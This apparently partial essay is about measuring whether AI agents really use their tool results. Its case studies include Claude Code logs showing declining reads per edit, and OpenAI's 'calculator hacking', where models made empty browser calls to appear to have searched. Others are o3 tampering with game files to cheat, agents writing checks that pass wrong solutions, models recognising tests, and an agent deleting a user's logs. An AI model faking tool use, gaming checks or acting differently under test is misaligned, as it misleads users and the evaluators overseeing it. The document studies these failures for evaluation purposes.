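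The ratio can fall because the agent makes smaller edits. An agent that reads five files and makes one edit scores 5. If it reads the same files but splits the same change into five edits, it scores 1. Splitting the change can also raise the share of edits without a recent read. If "recent" means within the last ten calls, and an agent reads a file once and then edits it 15 times in a row, the last five edits count as having no recent read. Both measures can get worse even when the agent has just as much information.

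The measures can also miss reads, because an agent can print a file with a shell command instead of the Read tool, or learn about it from a sub-agent. Sub-agents made 26% of Vanik's requests to the model in March. If the analysis kept each agent's history separate, a file that the main agent edited based on a sub-agent's report would count as unread. Combining the histories would make the file count as read, even though the main agent receives only the sub-agent's final result.

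Claude Code's rules make the 33.7% harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Opus 4.6 has to read a file in the current conversation before editing it. Until version 2.1.208, Claude Code refused every edit to a file that the agent had not read in the conversation or that had changed since the agent read it. The version current on 20 April was 2.1.116, so this rule should have applied throughout Vanik's logs. Most of the 5,028 edits therefore can't have been successful changes to files the agent had never opened. Some were probably to files it had read much earlier in the session, and others may have been attempts that Claude Code refused.

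A refused attempt is evidence that the agent would have edited the file without reading it first. An earlier read may have been adequate if the file hadn't changed and its text was still in the model's context, as the freshness rule requires. Evaluators could tell the two cases apart by looking up the result of each edit and the agent's last read of that file, however long ago.

A successful edit also has to quote the old text exactly, so the agent must have got that text from somewhere. The faults the report describes mostly involve the surrounding code. For example, the agent inserted new declarations between a function and the comment explaining it, and duplicated logic that already existed elsewhere in the file. An agent that reads only the lines it plans to change satisfies both measures and can still make these mistakes. According to the report, the agent in the good period also read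 related files, headers and tests, and searched for other uses of the code.

The report also gives a broader ratio of "research" to "mutation", which seems to count searches along with reads, and whole-file rewrites along with edits. This ratio fell by 68%, from 8.7 to 2.8, while reads per edit fell by 70%. The agent therefore doesn't seem to have simply replaced reads with searches, though the broader ratio may also miss reads through the shell.

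Software updates can also change these ratios. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code now omits its search tools by default, so searches appear in the log as shell commands. In June, Anthropic announced in its release notes that an agent could edit a file it had viewed with a single-file `grep` without a separate read. Each change either came after Vanik's logs or can't be dated to the period they cover, but anyone tracking the ratio now could mistake such an update for a change in how careful the agent is.

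### A small baseline and different work

The good period contains only about 1,160 edits and about 7% of all the tool calls in the analysis. If each edit were an independent sample, that would put the true share of edits made without a recent read between about 5% and 8%. But edits in one session tend to resemble each other, and Vanik was running only one to three sessions at a time in February, so the baseline may describe only a handful of programming tasks.

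The first week had 21.8 reads per edit, compared with 6.3 in the next, but it contains only three days because the logs begin on a Friday. It makes the decline look dramatic on a graph but has little effect on the average for the good period. Without that week, the decline would start between 5 and 6.5 instead of at 6.6, and would still be more than 60%.

Missing logs are a more serious problem. Vanik says Claude deleted his January logs, which contained most of his work from that month. The February data may be incomplete too. The report counts 1,498 requests to the model in February, but its percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first period alone. That would be more than ten calls per request, whereas Claude Code averaged 1.2 calls per tool-using step in TraceLab's data, so at least one of the report's counts is probably wrong.

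In early March, Vanik expanded from a few sessions on two parts of a codebase to between five and ten or more at once, across ten projects. The mix of work may have changed too, which alone could lower the ratio. Suppose the agent makes 10 reads per edit when tracking down a bug and 1.5 when writing a new component from a finished plan. If bug fixes account for 60% of edits, the overall ratio is

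0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 6.6

If they account for 6%, it is

0.06 × 10 + 0.94 × 1.5 ≈ 2.0

Such a large shift is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall in reads per edit. Comparing the ratio within one project and one kind of task would show how much.

### When did reading decline?

The weekly figures rule out some explanations for the first and largest fall.

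| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Logs begin on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | – |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | – |
| 23 February | 3.2 | – |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort falls from high to medium; Claude Code starts hiding reasoning text |
| 9 March | 2.2 | All reasoning text hidden from 12 March |
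| 16 March | 1.7 | – |
| 23 March | 2.0 | A bug starts clearing earlier reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Logs end on 1 April |

The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 more than two weeks before any of the model's reasoning text disappeared, although the report claims that the decline in quality "correlates precisely" with the hiding of that text. Vanik's expansion in early March also came too late to explain the fall in the ratio, but he may have moved on to a different stage of the same work in February.

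The length of the model's reasoning is a better match. The report estimates that the median block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month. Claude Code still showed all reasoning text then, so the missing text can't have caused this drop. Less reasoning may have led the agent to read fewer files, but a change of model or easier tasks could also have caused both declines.

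Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so the earliest sessions must have used another model. Some users in *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, preferred Opus 4.5 and had gone back to it. The report doesn't separate its counts by model, so it may be comparing two models as well as two periods.

### Other signs of worse work

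User interruptions don't depend on how reads are counted. Vanik stopped the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the good period, 1.9 times in the next, 5.9 times in the period from 8 March, and 11.4 times after 23 March. The first rate is based on only about 15 interruptions, but the increase is too large to be due to chance. Running more sessions should also have left him less time to watch each one, which would tend to lower the rate. The increase is therefore good evidence that he was less satisfied with the agent's work.

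The timing doesn't fit a simple link between reading and quality, though. Interruptions doubled when reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.8, then tripled in the next period, when reads per edit fell only to 2.0. Careless edits may have caused problems that took weeks to appear. A Hacker News user suggested that dozens of agents adding code so quickly had made the codebase hard for any agent to work on. Vanik may also have interrupted more readily once he suspected a problem.

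The report gives more weight to a script that stopped the agent from ending its turn when its message contained phrases such as "known limitation" or "good stopping point". The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik built it in response to the problem, adding each phrase after an incident, so the lack of earlier firings may mean only that the script wasn't running yet. Searching the February messages for the same phrases would be a fairer test.

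Claude also made mistakes in the report. The script's daily counts add up to 176 and its categories to 149, but the stated total is 173. The report marks 1.7 as the lowest weekly ratio, although the last week's is 1.6. It states that the model "always read the file first" in the good period, despite counting 72 edits without a recent read. These errors don't overturn the main counts, which a simple program can extract from the logs, but they are a reason for someone else to redo the counts before relying on the exact figures.

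### Anthropic's response

On 6 April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. He rejected the claim that hiding the reasoning text reduced the reasoning itself, and said the change affected only the user interface. He suggested that Claude might have misread its own logs because the stored sessions no longer contained the text.

Cherny accepted that two other changes would have affected how much the model reasoned. Adaptive thinking, the default from 9 February, lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the February decline. Cherny did not address the fall in reads per edit.

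Perhaps neither change applied to Vanik. On Hacker News, a user called noxa, who identified himself as the report's author, wrote that he had set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that Laurenzo also said maximum effort had not helped. If these settings were in place throughout, something else must be the cause, perhaps the new model or the work itself.

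In a later comment, Cherny discussed five sessions from another user who had set effort to high. The agent had invented facts, including a version number for an API and a list of software packages, on turns where it had produced no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking had allocated too little reasoning to some turns and suggested turning it off. The sessions are evidence of a link between less reasoning and unsupported claims, but there were only five, and they were chosen because something had gone wrong. The user who had provided them then turned adaptive thinking off and reported similar errors, while another user said that doing so had restored the earlier quality.

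On 23 April, Anthropic published a post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), which named three causes:

- **Lower default effort:** Anthropic changed the setting from high to medium on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April, calling it the wrong tradeoff.
- **Lost reasoning:** From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
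- **Shorter messages:** From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less reduced the quality of the agent's code.

Anthropic denied intentionally degrading its models and found no fault in its API or in the systems that run the models. Willison (2026) took the post-mortem as confirmation that the complaints had a real basis and that the software around the models was to blame. This reading is reasonable for the complaints as a whole, but it doesn't explain Vanik's February figures, because all three causes identified in the post-mortem came later, and the last came after his logs end. The post-mortem doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause.

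### From an alarm to a controlled test

Reads per edit has advantages as an early warning. It takes almost no computation and needs no model judge. Vanik's weekly ratio nearly halved in the week of 16 February, about three weeks before the date the report gives for the users' complaints. A team tracking the ratio could have started investigating when it fell.

An alarm for falling reads per edit works best when the team tracks each project and kind of task separately, includes reads made through the shell and by sub-agents, and records every change of model or software. When the ratio falls, the team can randomly sample edits from before and after the drop, hide the dates, and check whether the agent had seen the code that each edit relied on. If it had, the lower ratio may only mean that the agent worked more efficiently.

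To establish the cause, the team needs to test each setup on the same tasks. It could take 50 past changes with known correct results, restore the codebase to its state before each one, and give the tasks to the previous Opus model, to Opus 4.6 with a fixed amount of reasoning, and to Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking. Running each task five times with each setup would take 750 runs. Some tasks should include a trap, such as a function elsewhere in the code that breaks if the agent makes the obvious edit. Reviewers could score the results without knowing which setup produced them.

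If one condition led to fewer reads but no more errors, the missing reads were probably unnecessary. If it led to more errors too, the team could add a condition that requires the agent to read the relevant functions before editing. If errors then fell, that would be evidence that skipped reads had caused some of them. Any remaining difference in errors would suggest another cause, such as weaker reasoning about code the agent had already seen.

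Anthropic used a similar approach to find the effect of its instruction to write less. It removed individual lines from the system prompt, the model's general instructions, and reran its evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Weeks of earlier testing on a narrower set had found no problem, so fixed tasks are useful only if they cover the kind of work that might suffer. An outside benchmark tracker showed normal results while users were complaining about Claude Code. Short tasks scored pass or fail could easily miss problems that build up in long sessions.

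Users can't rerun Claude Code as it was in early February, because Anthropic controls the models and many of the settings. They can still assign new tasks at random to different effort and reasoning settings, so that a change in the work doesn't favour one setting. To compare a future version with today's, they would need to run a fixed set of tasks now and keep the complete logs.

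## Does a tool call show that the answer depends on its result?

An agent that reads fewer files may still have all the information it needs. An agent can also make a tool call before it answers and learn nothing relevant from it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then answered as if it had searched the web.

### The browser as a calculator

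OpenAI described the behaviour, which its staff called "calculator hacking", in a December 2025 post about tests that its researchers make from real ChatGPT conversations. It accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after the model's release. OpenAI blamed a training bug that "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use", according to a passage that the forum user Jayjader quoted from the post.

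Suppose a user asks how many people live in two towns in total. The model takes populations of 40,000 and 25,000 from memory, enters the sum in the browser tool, and answers "65,000" in a way that suggests it looked the figures up. A rule that requires a tool call before the answer would pass this run, as it would pass the agent that cited getTracks for its famous speakers. The tool's result supports only the addition, not the populations themselves. The answer does depend on the call in a narrow sense, since the model might have given a different total if the tool had returned one. An evaluator can tell that the model didn't look up the populations by reading the call's arguments, which contain a sum and no search terms.

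OpenAI added the behaviour to its pre-release tests, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the test "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The newest scores come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which calls the behaviour "calculator hacking". The researchers take real conversations up to a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A GPT-5 model then labels the reply, with access to the reasoning behind it. After the release, the same grader labels real replies, so they can compare their forecast with what happened.

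The rates are per 100,000 replies. "Lying about tools" is a separate category for replies that deceive the user about tool use.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, after release | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

Calculator hacking was therefore about three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, although OpenAI already knew about it. It was rare, at about one reply in 2,800, but that count includes replies where the model never opened the browser, so the rate among replies with a web call is higher. The figures also leave out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files.

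The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low and wrongly predicted a fall. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their replays and real use, and suspect the software that generated the replies. Their forecast for lying about tools was almost exact, so the method doesn't fail for every behaviour that involves tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had higher rates than GPT-5.4 in some tests of deceptive behaviour and lower rates in others, and warns that estimates of this kind probably contain meaningful bias.

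### What a reward for calls teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different ways of doing a task and becomes more likely to repeat those that receive a high reward. If the reward includes a bonus for calling a tool, the model can learn to make the simplest call that gets the bonus.

An invented example shows how. Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for any web call, and deducts 0.05 for the extra length of a real search. On an easy question, the model is right 95% of the time from memory and 97% after a search. On a hard question, the figures are 50% and 90%. The average rewards are:

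| What the model does | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Does a sum in the browser, then answers from memory | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Searches, then answers | 1.12 | 1.05 |

On hard questions, searching gets the highest reward with or without the bonus, so the bonus produces no additional useful searches. On easy questions, the model would do best to answer openly from memory if there were no bonus, but the bonus makes an empty call the best choice. This teaches the model to look as if it had searched. A model that misjudges which questions are easy will also make empty calls when it needs to search.

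Rewarding the use of a result is harder, because the training software has to detect whether the result affected the answer. Developers can train the model on questions whose answers have changed since it learned them, or alter the facts in a simulated environment. A model that ignores the result will then usually be wrong.

### A check has to be able to fail

An evaluator can catch an agent using a browser to do a sum just by reading the call's arguments. A call on the right subject is harder to judge. In run D, the agent looked up order 4821, but the order record would have looked the same whether or not the parcel had arrived.

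An answer can depend on the facts through a check only if the result of the check varies with the facts and the answer varies with the result. Run D doesn't meet the first condition, and the agent that reads the return status and refunds regardless doesn't meet the second.

How much a passed check should change anyone's mind follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if the claim is false)

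Suppose 90% of parcels have arrived, so the odds that a given parcel has arrived are 9 to 1. Reading the order record multiplies those odds by 1, because the record is equally likely to look that way whether or not the parcel has arrived. If a status lookup is right 90% of the time, a result of "received" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds are then 81 to 1, which leaves the 1.2% chance of a missing parcel in the earlier example.

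Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, makes the same point about agents that Huang made about checkers: if two situations look the same but require different actions, no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right choice. After a payment request times out, a stronger model may guess better whether to retry, but it can only find out whether the payment went through by using a different tool or making a further check. The interface is at fault in such a run, so an evaluator shouldn't penalize the agent.

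### Passed checks and wrong solutions

Agents that write their own checks can easily write ones that a wrong solution passes. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often this happens to agents that work through a command line. In one example, an agent wrote a script that had to wait until a database was ready. The script misread the database's address, taking the host and port for the database's name. It was valid code, so it would have passed a syntax check. The agent found the fault by running the part of the script that reads the address on a realistic address, which produced an error.

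To judge the checks, the researchers had to know whether the solution was correct when the agent checked it. Model judges identified the agent's first complete solution, which the paper calls the candidate, rather than its first check. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test on the result. The judges also recorded whether the agent's later checks exposed an error, exposed none or gave no usable result.

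They applied this to ten agents on the benchmark TerminalBench 2.1, with three runs per model.

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong candidates in which a check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Correct candidates that passed | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

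Only 51.5% of the candidate solutions that passed a check were correct. An evaluator who scored agents by how many of their runs included a check would give these agents a nearly perfect score.

A pass was still some evidence that a candidate was correct. Correct candidates passed about 90% of the time and wrong ones about 39%, so a pass multiplied the odds of a correct solution by about 2.3. The averages imply that roughly 31% of all candidates were correct, compared with about 52% of those that passed. An exposed error was much stronger evidence. It multiplied the odds of a wrong solution by about 6, and 92.7% of the candidates with an exposed error were wrong.

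The share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first candidate and the end of the run. This suggests that later work responded to the checks, but some of the gain may have come from work the agents would have done anyway. Luo and colleagues didn't alter any results, so they couldn't tell how much came from each. All ten agents ran in the same framework, which may itself have encouraged them to check, and the study left out runs whose state the researchers couldn't rebuild.

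The proposed remedy trains agents to repair faults as well as check for them. A weaker model works until it has a candidate solution, then a stronger model takes over, checks it and repairs any fault. The weaker model is trained on the stronger model's part of the run, but only if the final solution passes the official test. Across three models, this raised the share of tasks solved by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points, which was 4.5 to 8.6 points more than training on the stronger model's complete runs. One likely reason is that the weaker model practises on its own kinds of mistake.

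### Changing the result of the status lookup

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a result is to change the result. For run A, the evaluator can do this in four steps:

1. Copy the log up to the point where the agent receives the return status.
2. Make a second copy in which the status is "not received" and everything else is the same.
3. Have the agent continue 50 times from each copy, with a simulated refund tool so that no money moves.
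4. Count how often it says that the parcel has arrived.

The measure of dependence is the difference between the two rates:

D = P(says "arrived" | "received") − P(says "arrived" | "not received")

In this invented example, two agents take the test.

| Agent | Says "arrived" after "received" | Says "arrived" after "not received" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 49 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.92 |
| Y | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 0.04 |

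With rates p₁ and p₀ and n runs in each arm, the approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

which is about 0.08 for both agents. (The formula is rough when rates are this close to 0 or 1.) Agent X's answer clearly depends on the status. For agent Y, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.12, so it may ignore the status completely or use it occasionally. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

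The logs of agents X and Y look the same when the parcel has arrived, but agent Y would mislead nearly every customer whose parcel has not arrived. Agent X also made mistakes in three runs, where it read "not received" and said the opposite, as in run C.

The evaluator should score the refund separately from the statement, since an agent might correctly say that the parcel hasn't arrived and issue the refund anyway. The 100 runs also start from a single conversation about one order. Testing many orders, with a few runs of each in both versions, would show more about the agent in general. The margin would then have to reflect the number of orders as well as the number of runs.

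Replaying a conversation can change an agent's behaviour even if nobody edits it, so the altered runs need to be compared with 50 runs of the unaltered copy, not with the original log alone. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own past conversations and compared the results with its real replies. For the behaviours they forecast worst, most of the error came from differences between the replay and real use, and little from differences between the conversations.

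### When the difference misleads

An agent that uses evidence can still show a small difference if it has the same information from another source. Suppose the agent also read the carrier's tracking page, which shows that the warehouse signed for the parcel. If the evaluator changes only the return status, the agent still has good evidence of arrival and may reasonably say that the parcel has arrived. Changing only the tracking page might have no effect either. The evaluator has to change both, along with any customer messages or stored notes that mention the arrival, and see whether the answer changes.

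The altered result also has to be believable. If the status is "not received" but the record still has an arrival date and a warehouse worker's signature, an agent may conclude that the status is wrong. The edit should change every field that would differ in a real record of a missing parcel.

A simulated environment is harder to keep realistic when an agent makes many calls after the altered one, because later replies have to be consistent with the change. Williams and colleagues studied the realism of simulated tool replies more generally, using OpenAI's internal coding sessions. One language model generated the replies, and another judged which ending of a session was simulated and which was real. With no extra help for the simulator, the judge mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original session,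 the codebase as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. That is close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable, but the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might be better at telling them apart.

An agent may also behave differently if something artificial makes it suspect a test. Given complete runs, GPT-5.2 classified 99–100% of those from standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Starting from real logs is therefore a good way to make a dependence test harder to recognise, as long as the altered result doesn't reveal the test.

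A large difference can also mislead, because an agent may accept whatever a tool returns. Agent X would score just as well if it also accepted a status for the wrong order, or a reading from a source that is often wrong. To check for this, the evaluator can make an edit that should not change the answer, such as having the lookup return the status of the wrong order, 4812. The agent should notice the wrong number and look again. If it accepts the result, it will tell the customer that the parcel hasn't arrived.

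How much the answer should change depends on how reliable the source is. With a lookup that is right only 60% of the time, and the losses assumed earlier, the best decision was to issue the refund whatever status the lookup returned. An agent that issued the refund in both arms would therefore be acting correctly, even though the difference in its refund decisions would be zero. It should still be less certain when it tells the customer about the parcel.

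### Controls for altered runs

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with flawed inputs, and their controls also suit a dependence test. They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of the tools and the fields those tools return. For each of these four inputs, they removed needed information, added irrelevant information or replaced true information with false information. They applied the resulting 12 kinds of edit to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks.

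A second language model reviewed each edit. It checked that the edit changed only one of the four inputs, kept the goal the same, left at least one way to succeed, and still allowed the task to run. The researchers discarded any edit that failed and generated another. Every altered task had an unaltered version, and the researchers used the same software and scoring for both. If an edit removed something essential, the agent could still succeed by asking for it.

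These rules exclude several other explanations for a difference in the agent's behavior. If the evaluator changed the customer's request as well as changing the parcel's status to "not received", they couldn't tell which change had affected the agent. If the edit made the refund tool fail, the agent might stop issuing refunds for a reason unrelated to the parcel.

In AgentPerturb the correct outcome stays the same, so a good agent should succeed in both versions. The scorer for the refund test, however, needs a separate correct answer for each arm, because the correct answer changes with the status and a good agent should change its answer to match.

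AgentPerturb kept the correct outcome fixed, so its results also show how easily an edit can change behaviour when it shouldn't. The average score of ten models fell by 21.8% (from 70.3 to 55.0) on APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks, and by 26.4% (from 25.0 to 18.4) on Toolathlon, which tests long sequences of tool use. On APEX-Agents, adding irrelevant information did the most damage of any kind of edit, on average over five of the models. An evaluator who alters a result and sees a different answer should therefore check that an irrelevant edit of similar size doesn't have the same effect.

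The loss varied greatly between models. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although they scored only a point apart on a general index of ability. One model's dependence score is therefore a poor guide to another's, even when both models come from the same developer.

Xu and colleagues also read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding at the unaltered version. The agent rarely questioned the altered input and often relied on the false information without checking it. Because all these runs failed, they can't show how often the agent noticed a problem and recovered. Some may also have failed by chance. Rerunning the unaltered tasks would show how often the agent fails a task it had passed before.

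### Does making the call change behaviour?

In a related method, evaluators leave the tool's result unchanged and test whether the call made a difference. Gerson and Aditya used this method to study why models cheat at games. The models played noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board, or chess, against a computer opponent. They could cheat by tampering with the game's files, or exchange points for a hint about the next move.

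To measure the effect of an action Aᵢ on an outcome m, the researchers restarted a run just after the action and just before it, and compared the averages:

E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁]

The study examined four runs by OpenAI's o3, with 20 restarts from before each action and 20 from after it. Among the restarted runs that either took a hint or cheated, it measured the share that took a hint.

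In one run, the most influential action was o3's attempt to read its opponent's source code. The code was compiled, so o3 received only an error message, but it was still more likely to cheat after the attempt than when it restarted from the point just before. In another run, the influential step was starting the practice game without trying to read the code, and the share of hints rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 over four actions. Trying to read the code had no such effect on GPT-5.

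So a call can change what an agent does next even if the result contains nothing useful. In this study, an action includes the call, its result and any reasoning just before it, and the effect may have come from the reasoning. Before o3 tried to read the code, it had written that it would ideally avoid hints to maximise its score. The attempt may have been a sign that o3 was already leaning towards cheating, or seeing the attempt in the log may have encouraged further attempts to cheat.

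The evidence is limited. With 20 restarts in each arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference between rates of 0.5 and 0.8 is about 0.28, and it is wider if the agent neither cheats nor takes a hint in some runs. Gerson and Aditya describe their evidence as moderate.

This method measures the effect of the decision to look, so it can also miss dependence on the result that changing the result would reveal. Suppose agent X always reads the return status. If it restarts from just before the lookup, it makes the same lookup, sees "received" again and gives the same answer. The difference between before and after the lookup is therefore zero, even though the answer depends almost completely on the status.

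### When a check makes no difference to the outcome

Wang tested what a verification tool adds by comparing matched pairs of agents with the same task, starting state, model and injected fault. Only one agent in each pair could check the true state afterwards. The fault was a false report from the tool used to make the requested change, claiming either success when the change hadn't happened or failure when it had. Wang measured whether the agent's final claim was wrong.

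Over 144 pairs, verification reduced the rate of wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18.1 to 37.5. The average hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Reduction in wrong final claims |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 points |

Verification could not improve GPT-5.6 Sol's score because the model already reported cautiously when it had no way to check, and so avoided the false claims that verification was meant to prevent. The zero doesn't mean that it ignored the check, since its logs show that it received the evidence and could use it.

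A better measure for such a model would also count how often it gives a definite and correct answer. "I can't confirm that the refund went through" is not a false claim, but a customer would rather know whether it did. If checking turned cautious answers into definite ones, the model's answers would depend on the check even though its error rate stayed the same.

In 27 further pairs, only part of a requested change had gone through, and the tool's report overstated what had been done. Verification raised the share of correct final claims by 51.9 percentage points, with an interval from 25.9 to 77.8. Wang designed all these tasks so that the check would matter, so the figures measure the effect of verification when a tool's report is false, not how often tools give false reports in ordinary use.

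### What happens inside the model

Even a difference of 0.92 doesn't show how the agent gets from the status to its answer. One agent might take "received" to mean that the parcel is at the warehouse. Another might have learned only to say that a parcel hasn't arrived when the status contains the word "not". Both would pass the test, but they would disagree on other statuses. The second agent would say that a parcel marked "in transit" has arrived and that one marked "received, not yet inspected" hasn't.

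An evaluator can separate these two agents by testing more statuses, without looking inside the model. But some rule will always fit all the tested cases and fail on another. Similarly, Gerson and Aditya claim to have found which actions lead to cheating, a fact about the structure of a run, but they make no claim about the motives or thoughts behind it.

The model's written reasoning may help, but it can also mislead. In one GPT-5.4 test, researchers gave the model a hint and checked whether it affected the answer. In many cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint and seemed to use it, yet the grader found no effect on the final answer. OpenAI thinks the grader may have missed subtle effects, but couldn't rule out that the model overstated its use of the hint.

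However, models don't seem to be good at disguising their reasoning. When users told GPT-5.4 to write its reasoning in a particular way, such as without certain words, it did so in only 0.3% of cases where the reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. This is some evidence that long reasoning isn't written for show. Reasoning may still become less useful to evaluators. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has lower "monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer its behaviour from its reasoning.

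For many purposes, how the agent reaches its decision doesn't matter. A shop that wants its agent to refund only returned parcels just needs the refunds to match each parcel's status. If the tests cover every status in the shop's system, in conversations like those with real customers, a consistently large difference in refund rates between returned parcels and others is good evidence that the agent is reliable.

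The process matters more when the agent will meet cases that nobody has tested. The shop may add a new status, or a carrier may start sending updates in another language. An agent that understands the status will probably cope, while one that relies on a particular word may not. The process also matters if the agent can recognise tests and behaves differently in them, because even a thorough set of altered runs would then be weak evidence of how it behaves with customers.

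The shop can add a new status to the tests before the agent handles real returns, and repeat the tests when the model changes. The rate of calculator hacking more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a good result for one version shouldn't count as evidence about the next.
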